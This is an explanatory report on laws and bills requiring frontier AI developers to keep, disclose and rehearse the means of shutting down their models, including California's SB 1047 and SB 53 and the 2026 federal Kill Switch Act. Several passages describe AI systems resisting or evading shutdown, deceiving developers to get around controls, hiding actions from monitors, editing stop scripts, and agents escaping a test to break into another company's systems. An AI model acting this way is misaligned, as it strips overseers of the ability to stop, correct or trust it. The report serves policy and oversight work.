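# Proposals to require shutdown and emergency-response exercises at frontier AI developers

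## What is a shutdown exercise at an AI developer?

In a shutdown exercise, an AI company practises stopping one of its own models. In the least demanding form, the people who would decide on a stop talk through a made-up emergency. In the most demanding form, engineers halt real computing jobs or cut off real users, and then bring everything back. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually identify them by computing power, spending or revenue.

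Shutdown exercises take their method from ordinary emergency planning, but the concern behind them is particular to AI. That concern is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot readily stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It advised developers to set their escalation procedures in advance and hold regular training exercises.

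Lawmakers have tended to start with the means of shutting models down. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which never became law, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the means of shutting down models they already offer to others. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced it in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

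### What there is to stop

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, distinguishes external deployment, in which customers or the public use a system, from internal deployment, in which the developer uses it for its own purposes. Customers can be using one version while engineers train its successor and the company's programmers work with a copy that nobody outside has seen. An instruction to shut down the model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which versions and activities to stop.

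One thing a developer may need to shut down is a training run. The first stage, pre-training, lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them, so a run may be ended by either the engineers who launched it or the company that owns the chips. SB 1047 covered both. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's duties for operators of large computing clusters included being able to shut down resources that a customer is using to train an advanced model. A run has stopped when no chip is still updating the model's weights. The partly trained model still exists, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the latest one. In later stages of training, the model may attempt tasks with software tools, and a halt must then also end whatever the model is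 doing in its practice environment.

A developer has the finest control over public inference. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can suspend one account, slow all traffic, switch off a single feature or refuse every request. Public inference has fully stopped when no request from outside the company gets an answer. Google made a partial stop in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites that pause as a minor precedent for emergency response. Governments can also cut off access. Around June 2026, US Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new models from the developer Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies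 would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

None of that affects internal deployment. A developer could turn away every customer and still have thousands of copies of the same model writing code for its own staff. In most cases, only the developer, or the owner of any hardware it rents, can stop this use. Internal use counts as stopped only when no employee, internal tool or scheduled job can still call the model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little. Zhang and colleagues list suspending internal access, as well as public access, among the ways to contain an emergency.

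An AI agent is harder to shut down than a model on its own. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. If the developer stops inference, the agent can make no more decisions, but the effects of its earlier actions remain. Any orders it placed or messages it sent still stand, and a program it installed on somebody else's server keeps running until the server's owner finds and removes it. The customer who operates the agent can also disconnect its tools or cancel its passwords, often faster than the developer could. The shutdown is complete only when the agent can take no new action and somebody has dealt with the orders, messages and programs it left behind.

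Large cloud companies also host copies of other firms' models in their own data centres and sell access to them. A developer that switches off its own servers does not necessarily switch off these copies. Who can stop them depends on the contract and the technical arrangement between the two firms. The developer may be able to shut them down remotely, or it may only be able to phone the cloud company and ask. A cloud company can also act on its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that computing providers could suspend access to the hardware that a runaway model would need to spread. A hosted copy has stopped when the cloud company's machines no longer run it, and the developer may have to rely on the cloud company to confirm this.

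Shutdown is most limited when a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw the download page and shut down its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because the developer can no longer gate access, monitor use or roll the model back, and a repair helps only those users who choose to install it. A government can do somewhat more. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that a US ban could bind the platforms that distribute the weights and the cloud companies that run them, but concedes that it could not easily reach offshore facilities. At best, then, stopping a published model means making it harder to get. SB 1047 limited "full shutdown"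 to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded copies held by others.

Stopping a model is also different from deleting it. A company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), presumably so that investigators could work out what went wrong.

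### Five duties

A law can impose five different shutdown requirements on a developer. They sound alike, and saying that a bill "requires a kill switch" doesn't make clear which of them it contains.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Keep the technical and organisational means to stop a model | Whether those means would work on the day |
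| Disclosure | State, publicly or to a regulator, whether it has such means | Whether it has any: "none" can be a truthful answer |
| Demonstration | Show an outside party, at least once, that the stop works | Whether it still works a year later |
| Rehearsal | Hold exercises at intervals, in discussion or on real systems | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |
| Obedience | Restrict or stop a model when a government lawfully orders it | Whether the company can do so quickly, or at all |

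The Kill Switch Act would require a company within its scope to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use them after certain incidents. The Act would not require drills, so a company could comply for years and then attempt its first complete shutdown during an emergency. Officials would have to verify that the company had carried out an order, through means such as an audit or on-site inspection. That check would come after the emergency stop, when a failure would already have caused harm, so it is no substitute for a demonstration beforehand.

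Disclosure is the easiest of the five to comply with and the easiest to overrate. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, with some redactions, that described the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. The protocol would let outsiders judge whether the conditions are sensible and hold the company to them later, but it is not evidence that a shutdown would work.

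Demonstration and rehearsal overlap, since an outside observer can sit in on an exercise. But a demonstration is for the observer's benefit, while a rehearsal is for the company's own staff, who learn the procedure and find its faults. A company can prepare for a demonstration by choosing the day, putting its best engineers on shift and stopping a system it knows well. A company that rehearses every month in private may be very good at stopping its models without having given the public any reason to believe that it is.

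### Tabletop, functional and live exercises

In the United States, much of the vocabulary emergency managers use for exercises comes from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a general doctrine for planning and evaluating exercises that agencies and private organisations can adapt to their own hazards. The *HSEEP Manual* (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. It recommends a programme that grows more complex over the years, though not necessarily by moving from one type to the next in strict order.

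The tabletop exercise is the best-known kind of discussion-based exercise. A facilitator presents a scenario set at an imagined point in time, and the participants work through the problems it raises. According to the manual, they should understand that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", so that they admit what they do not know. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a more advanced version in which the facilitator feeds in scripted messages that change the situation as the group talks. At an AI developer, the scenario might begin at two o'clock on a Sunday morning with a report that a model in internal use has been copying files to an unknown server. Without touching a computer, the head of security, a company lawyer, the duty engineer and a senior executive have to decide who may order a stop and which systems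 it covers. Twenty minutes in, they receive a message that a hospital group relies on the same model.

A functional exercise runs in real time and puts staff in their working roles, but usually simulates the movement of people and equipment. Controllers follow a prepared list of events to keep the exercise within bounds, and colleagues in a "simulation cell" play the outside parties. For a shutdown, the duty engineer might receive a simulated alarm through the real paging system, convene the real incident team and type the real commands on a replica of the company's computing cluster. Controllers would answer the telephone as the cloud partner and the government. The company would learn how long its people take to reach a decision and carry it out, but not whether the production system would shut down.

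Answering that last question requires a live exercise, in which the company stops and restores real computing jobs, services or access. HSEEP has no category called "live exercise". Its nearest equivalents are the drill, which checks one function in one organisation against an established standard, and the full-scale exercise, which often involves several organisations and moves real resources. In a drill, engineers might halt one real training job, confirm that its chips have gone idle, and restart it from the last saved copy. In a full-scale exercise, the developer, a cloud partner and a government office might together withdraw a model from one region for an hour.

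Computer-security guidance draws the boundary differently. *Maintaining Effective Information Technology (IT) Security Through Test, Training, and Exercise Programs* (Radack, 2006), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves "exercise" for simulations. It defines a "test" as a measured check on a system in its operational environment, for example by cutting the system's power. By that usage, halting a real training job is a test, so a company could comply with a law that required only "exercises" without ever stopping anything.

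An exercise of any type under HSEEP should end with an after-action report, which records strengths and weaknesses, and an improvement plan, which sets out corrective actions for the organisation to track to completion.

### Why an untested stop may fail

Most of the likely causes of failure are mundane. The engineer on duty may not know whether she can cut off paying customers without the consent of a director who cannot be reached. The tool staff use to confirm the shutdown may run on the model they are stopping, or a customer's essential service may have no fallback. The contact list for the cloud partner may name someone who has left. A command that once halted every server may miss a newer cluster because nobody updated the script. A written plan can look complete despite all of these faults. Radack's examples of tests include a timed check of whether a chain of emergency phone calls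 reaches everyone, and she recommends repeating such events periodically, after organisational changes and after changes to the plan. The NIST standard she cites required US federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency and incident-response plans at least once a year, but frontier developers reorganise and replace their software much more often than that.

The AI system may also interfere with the company's attempt to stop it, a problem that has no counterpart in a fire drill. Incidents that would permit an order under the Kill Switch Act include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a model's concealment of its actions from a shutdown mechanism. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If a developer's stop command passes through software that its own agents can edit,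 the developer would learn little from a rehearsal in which the model does not interfere.

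## Did California's SB 1047 require developers to rehearse a shutdown?

The final text of SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024, would not have explicitly required developers to rehearse a shutdown. It would have required them to build a means of shutting down their models and to describe in writing when they would use it. A strict auditor or state agency might have interpreted some of the clauses on audits, annual reviews and signed compliance statements as requiring a test.

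### What a developer had to be able to stop

The bill applied to "covered models", which it defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, where the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that further trained a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

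SB 1047 required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting a model's initial training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Derivatives included plain copies, lightly retrained versions and copies combined with other software, a category that would include most agents. The requirement applied even to models and copies used only inside the company.

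The bill set no time limit for "promptly," so it left open whether a company that needed six hours would comply. It also left the method to the company. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document sympathetic to the bill, lists full shutdowns among the things for which the bill prescribed no specific method. Because the duty applied before the first training run, a developer that wanted to check its mechanism at that stage would have had to try it on an older model or a dummy job, which the bill allowed but did not require.

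The same clause also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. This duty arose at the moment of shutdown, when it would be late to discover that a hospital group or a water utility depended on the model. A careful company would have listed such customers beforehand and talked through what each would do without the service, but the bill did not require either step.

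### The written protocol

The safety protocol, with its conditions for a full shutdown, had to be objective and specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. It also had to explain in detail how the company would meet the bill's other requirements, including the shutdown capability. The company then had to follow the protocol as written and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

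This would have given voluntary promises some force. A developer that wrote into its protocol that it would halt a training job every quarter would have had to do so. But a developer that promised no drills would not have had to run any, and a cautious company lawyer might well have advised leaving them out of the protocol.

### Could another clause have reached a drill?

The bill required the protocol to set out a procedure for testing whether a model, or a derivative of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. One kind of critical harm involved a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them, so a thorough tester might have checked whether a model resists being switched off. That would test the model's behaviour, but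 it would not show whether the duty engineer can reach the director or whether the stop command covers the newest cluster. The testing clause also weakens any argument that the bill implied a shutdown test, since it suggests that the drafters would have stated such a requirement if they had wanted one.

The annual reviews came closer to requiring a rehearsal. Each year, a developer had to review its protocol and re-evaluate the "procedures, policies, protections, capabilities, and safeguards" it had put in place. The bill called the shutdown mechanism a "capability," so the list fairly clearly covered it. But a developer could re-evaluate the mechanism by discussing it in a meeting, without testing it.

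Outside audits were more likely to lead to a shutdown rehearsal. From January 1, 2026, every developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to assess its compliance with all the bill's developer duties, including the one on shutdown. The auditor's report would have had to assess in detail the steps the company had taken to comply and its internal controls, and list any failures to comply. To decide whether a company could "promptly enact a full shutdown", an auditor could have read the written procedure and interviewed staff, or asked to watch the procedure work. The bill entitled auditors to see unredacted "materials", which seems to mean documents, but gave them no express right to have a system switched off.

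The Government Operations Agency could have filled that gap. The bill required it to issue binding rules by January 1, 2027, a year after the first audits fell due, to ensure, among other things, the "effectiveness" of the auditing process. Those rules could arguably have barred auditors from confirming a shutdown capability without seeing a recent test. (The clause requiring auditors to follow the agency's rules mistakenly cited the subdivision on computing thresholds, but the intention is clear enough.) Even so, such a rule would have produced a yearly demonstration rather than a rehearsal.

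The bill also required the agency to publish annual guidance, which could describe the developers' duties in more detail. Shutdown exercises would have been a natural subject, but developers only had to "consider" the guidance. It might have had more effect in court, where a judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol and its implementation with those of companies building comparable models. Once two or three large developers were holding regular drills, a competitor that held none would have had to explain why.

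The bill would also have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a compliance statement each year and describe the testing "or other evaluation" behind it. An officer certifying that the company could stop its models might have insisted on a trial shutdown first, but that wording would have let the officer rely on a review of the paperwork.

The penalties gave developers little reason to go further. The state could have fined a developer only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. A company whose shutdown script had stopped working unnoticed would have faced no fine until the failure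 caused such harm or posed such a threat. The Attorney General could have sought a court order to fix the script sooner, but only after learning that it was broken.

If a shutdown had failed in a real emergency, the state would probably have heard about it. The bill required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours, and the definition included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is less clear whether a failed drill would have counted, since it would only have revealed an existing risk. Even so, a nervous company might have seen the reporting duty as one more reason not to run drills.

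### The companies that own the chips

Operators of large computing clusters had a similar duty. The bill defined a cluster as machines linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of the minimum size would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have written policies and procedures for several tasks, including implementing the capability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run its models.

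This second switch matters because it sits outside the developer's own software. If the developer's stop command failed, or a model interfered with it, the cluster's operator could still cut off the machines. But the bill placed fewer checks on the operator than on the developer. The operator did not need a yearly outside audit or have to state when it would shut the machines down. It also did not have to consider the effect on critical infrastructure, although it would probably know much less than the developer about who depends on a model. Fines were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations, but they could be imposed even if no one had been harmed.

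The bill did not require the developer and the cluster operator to test their shutdown controls together, or even to share contact details. A joint drill could have shown which of them would act first.

### How the clause changed between drafts

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, under a slightly different title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). That version defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of a covered model, including all its copies and derivatives, on "all computers and storage devices within custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition expressly included machines that someone else provided remotely under an agreement, such as rented cloud servers, but did not separately mention training.

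The first version also let a developer avoid the shutdown requirement by making a "positive safety determination", which it could do if it could reasonably rule out that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The final text removed this exemption, so developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, however harmless they believed it to be. That change matters for loss of control, which may involve a model that its developer had wrongly judged to be safe.

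By the spring, legislative staff were calling the clause a "kill switch" in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 draft. That draft would also have let a court order a full shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text still allowed injunctions but no longer listed a shutdown order as a remedy. The cluster operators' duty widened slightly. The March draft required them to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", and by August that condition had been removed.

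The audit requirements also became stricter. The February bill required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", while the final version required an independent audit every year. Neither version required developers to test the shutdown itself.

### The objection about open-weight models

Defenders of open-weight AI objected that a kill switch is impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download. If the law had required developers to be able to stop every copy, it would in effect have banned the most advanced open-weight models, because no company could lawfully have trained a covered model and then published its weights.

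The strength of this objection depended on the draft. The February definition referred to machines in the possession of "a person" without saying which person, so it could mean only the company carrying out the shutdown or anybody with a copy. In a later draft, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarised it, a full shutdown covered training, "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because the condition of control applied only to the derivatives, it could be argued that the developer had to be able to stop the original model wherever it was running. The final text applied the condition to the model too.

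With that wording, the bill's supporters could answer that the shutdown requirement does not cover released copies held by other people. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives this reading, and the final text plainly supports it.

Other clauses of the bill could still have deterred open-weight developers. The bill barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. This prohibition also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. A company thinking of publishing its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies, and its inability to recall them would have counted against release.

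Because the duty covered only controlled copies, a developer that gave away more copies had to be able to stop a smaller share of them. The final text also left "controlled" undefined and dropped the earlier reference to machines provided under an agreement. Under the February wording, a developer might have had to secure a way of stopping a copy that a cloud company hosted. Under the August wording, it could argue that the cloud company was in control. An exercise involving both firms would have quickly shown which of them could stop the copy in practice, regardless of which legally controlled it.

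### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an entry in a legislation tracker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reprinted long extracts from his veto message in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the successor bill.

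In those extracts, Newsom mainly objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

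None of this was an argument against being able to shut a model down. His point about size does apply to the shutdown clause, because SB 1047 would not have required a stop mechanism for a dangerous model that cost $40 million to train. But that is a reason to extend the requirement to more models, and the next bill did the opposite.

### What happened to shutdown in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 drew on that report. The new bill relied mainly on transparency. It would require large developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, but would mostly let them choose their own methods.

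In July 2025 Wiener accepted a set of committee amendments, one of which brought shutdown back as a disclosure requirement. A developer's published protocol for responding to critical safety incidents would have to state "whether the large developer has the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models that it owned and controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that, unlike SB 1047, the bill "does not mandate that a developer maintain the technical ability". Only developers that kept control of their models would have to make this disclosure, which addressed the open-weight objection in advance.

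The amendment was also narrower than SB 1047 in its details. It referred to copies of models and did not mention halting a training run. It applied to copies "owned and controlled" by the developer, whereas SB 1047 had required only control, so a customer's own retrained version running on the developer's servers might not have been covered. Still, a public yes or no from each large developer would have been useful. The same amendments would have barred materially false or misleading statements about the protocol and, from 2030, required annual independent audits of whether the developer was following it.

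SB 53 became law without the shutdown question or the auditors. The Assembly amended the bill again on September 5, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not mention shutting down a model. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary that describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

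Instead of a specific requirement on shutdown, the law has a general one on incident response. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million. The law sets no minimum for what the description must contain, so a company could provide a detailed shutdown plan or just a paragraph about assembling a response team.

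Only four kinds of incident count. The first two are loss of control of a model and theft of, or tampering with, its weights, and each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. For loss of control, the July version had also included loss of property. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that ran uncontrolled on another company's servers for a weekend would probably not qualify if it hurt nobody and didn't deceive its own developer.

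The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law sets no deadline for containing the model, and it gives the Office no role in preparing for such an incident, although agencies like it routinely run emergency exercises. The state returned to the subject in its 2026 recommendations.

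A shutdown drill can still become mandatory, but only through the developer's own commitments, much as under SB 1047. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if that framework commits it to a yearly shutdown exercise, it has to hold one. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

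## What would the federal bills of 2026 require?

On July 23, 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government stop a frontier AI model. Neither would expressly require a developer to rehearse a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to have the means to shut a model down. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government wider powers, including over training and internal deployment, but would not expressly require a company to be able to comply with an order to stop.

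Two other proposals had not become formal bills by late November. Anthropic drafted the AEGIS Act and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

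| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Role of the courts | Duty to have a stop mechanism | Duty to hold exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | Review after the order | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Review of final orders; almost none before that | Not expressly | Not expressly, though regulations might add one |
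| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Approval before any halt | None in Baker Botts' summary | None in Baker Botts' summary |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not named in the announcement | A "serious and immediate danger" | Not described in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |

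### Which companies the Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) wrote the Kill Switch Act to amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would apply to companies that operate a "covered technology", or a system that incorporates one, and offer the technology to outsiders through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It would cover only companies that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Because this threshold is set only in dollars, falling prices would exempt increasingly large models.

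The conditions on outside access and revenue leave some gaps. A laboratory could spend $2 billion training a model, keep it entirely to itself and fall outside the Act. A company in its first year of sales could also fall outside it. A company that uses its model mainly to improve its own advertising could argue that little of its income comes "from such technology".

It is less clear whether the shutdown duty covers an unreleased model at a company that sells other models. The company would qualify as a covered entity because of its public products, and the unreleased model could meet the $100 million test by itself. The duty to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" therefore seems to cover it. But the company could argue that the definition refers throughout to "such technology", meaning the one on sale. This ambiguity matters because developers use their most capable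 models heavily in-house before release.

The definition also covers some companies that have never trained a model. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model and earns enough from it would need its own way to stop the model.

The final text of SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so the old objection about open-weight models applies to it too. The Secretary of Homeland Security could address this objection by regulation. The Act would require the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider, among other factors, how a company makes its weights available.

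### The four actions and the graduated measures

Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to take four actions:

- stop the model's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the technology down.

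The Act does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. A sensible rule would define shutdown to also cover whatever remains active after inference stops, such as an agent's scheduled jobs and its connections to other systems.

The Act lists four actions, and halting a training run is not one of them. "Shut down such technology" might cover it, but the Act defines the technology as a system "developed utilizing" a certain amount of computing, which fits a finished model better than one halfway through its first training run. The phrase more plausibly covers further training of a model that already meets the definition, but even then a company could reasonably argue that Congress left training off the list.

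The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company might slow the model's responses, restrict its users, cut its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The reference to computing power is the closest the Act comes to addressing training, because a company can use the same chips to train models and to run them.

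The fallback measure goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to take critical infrastructure into account during a shutdown but did not mention an alternative service. It is also the measure most likely to fail without practice, because the earlier version may lack a feature that a customer's software now relies on, or the company may have reassigned the servers that ran it.

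The bill would only require the Secretary to consider the measures in this graduated framework, along with the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could issue a rule that contains none of them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) therefore overstates the text in describing the bill as establishing the framework.

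### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that last category is so wide that it could include an agent that deletes a customer's files while trying to tidy a folder, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

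A dangerous ability that no model has yet used would not count under the Act. Lieu's office justifies the bill partly by pointing to the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law to block access to Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. But the Act may not have given Homeland Security a better tool in that case, because the concern was about the models' abilities rather than anything they had done.

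An order "may include" any of the four actions, which suggests that it could also include others. The Secretary might therefore be able to order a company to halt training, even though the company would have had no duty to prepare for that.

The company would have to notify users of the order and confirm that it had complied, "as soon as practicable". Unless the order set a deadline, a company that had never practised a shutdown might take two days over one that another company's staff could finish in ten minutes, and could still claim to have acted as soon as practicable.

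A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. A company at the bottom of the revenue range earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered technology, so even the lower fine could exceed that amount. Before fining a company, the Secretary would have to hold a hearing if the company wanted one, and consider whether it had acted in good faith and reported its own violation.

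### Would anyone test the switch?

Federal officials would audit a shutdown only after ordering one. Several other clauses affect whether a company would have reason to test its shutdown mechanism before such an order.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. If a model edited the script meant to stop it during a planned drill, the company would apparently not have to report this to Homeland Security, and the Secretary could not issue an order because of it, even though it is close to the worst result a drill could have. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since testers routinely provoke bad behaviour and might look less hard for it if they had to report each case. A narrower exclusion could still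 have required a report when a model defeats the real stop mechanism.

The same exclusion might cover an incident that the sponsors cite in support of the bill, because OpenAI could have argued that its agents broke into Hugging Face during structured testing. The Act requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming and does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still have applied after the agents left their controlled environment.

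Another clause excuses minor violations, and violations caused by a technical defect, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This removes one reason to avoid drills, because a company that found in a rehearsal that its stop command missed a cluster could fix the command and face no fine. But a company that never tested the command could discover the same defect during a real emergency, repair it in three weeks and claim the same protection. Read literally, the clause might even protect a company that failed to carry out an order, because it covers violations of the whole section.

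The Secretary might still be able to use the rulemaking power to require exercises, and the best argument for this rests on the word "maintain". A company has not maintained a mechanism that no longer works, so a rule could reasonably require evidence that it does, such as the result of a yearly test. The rulemaking is also annual, so the Secretary could tighten the rules as the agency learned more.

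The argument against is that the Act tells the Secretary to require a technical capability and incident reports, but puts guidance on shutting models down in a separate clause about voluntary standards. CISA's deadline to publish those standards would be 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the first binding rule. The standards could recommend drills, but companies could ignore the recommendation. A court might well conclude that Congress wanted the methods of shutdown to stay voluntary.

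A rule requiring periodic technical tests would probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring tabletop exercises, because the Act refers to a *technical* capability, and a tabletop exercise mostly tests whether people can make a decision. The Secretary could also investigate a company and demand documents and testimony, and so obtain the records of any drills it had held. The public would be unlikely to see these records, because the Act exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from federal and state freedom-of-information laws.

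### Arguments over the Kill Switch Act

Supporters of the bill, including Lieu's office and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argue in the office's announcement that no existing law guarantees that the largest AI companies can shut down their own systems. The office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a "guaranteed shutdown capability". The bill would fill only part of this legal gap. It would require companies to have a shutdown mechanism and fine those that lack one, but a guarantee would also need some evidence that the mechanism works.

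Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He predicts that developers able to monitor and stop their agents will release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. That depends on customers trusting the developers' controls. A bank deciding whether to let an agent move money would learn more from a record of successful tests than from a supplier's statement that it complies with the Act.

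The main critic in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and he expects officials to misuse it. He also argues that a legal minimum would become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet but not try to exceed. This criticism is fair for a duty that a company can satisfy on paper, but weaker for a duty to show results, because a company can't pass a well-designed drill by pointing to its documents.

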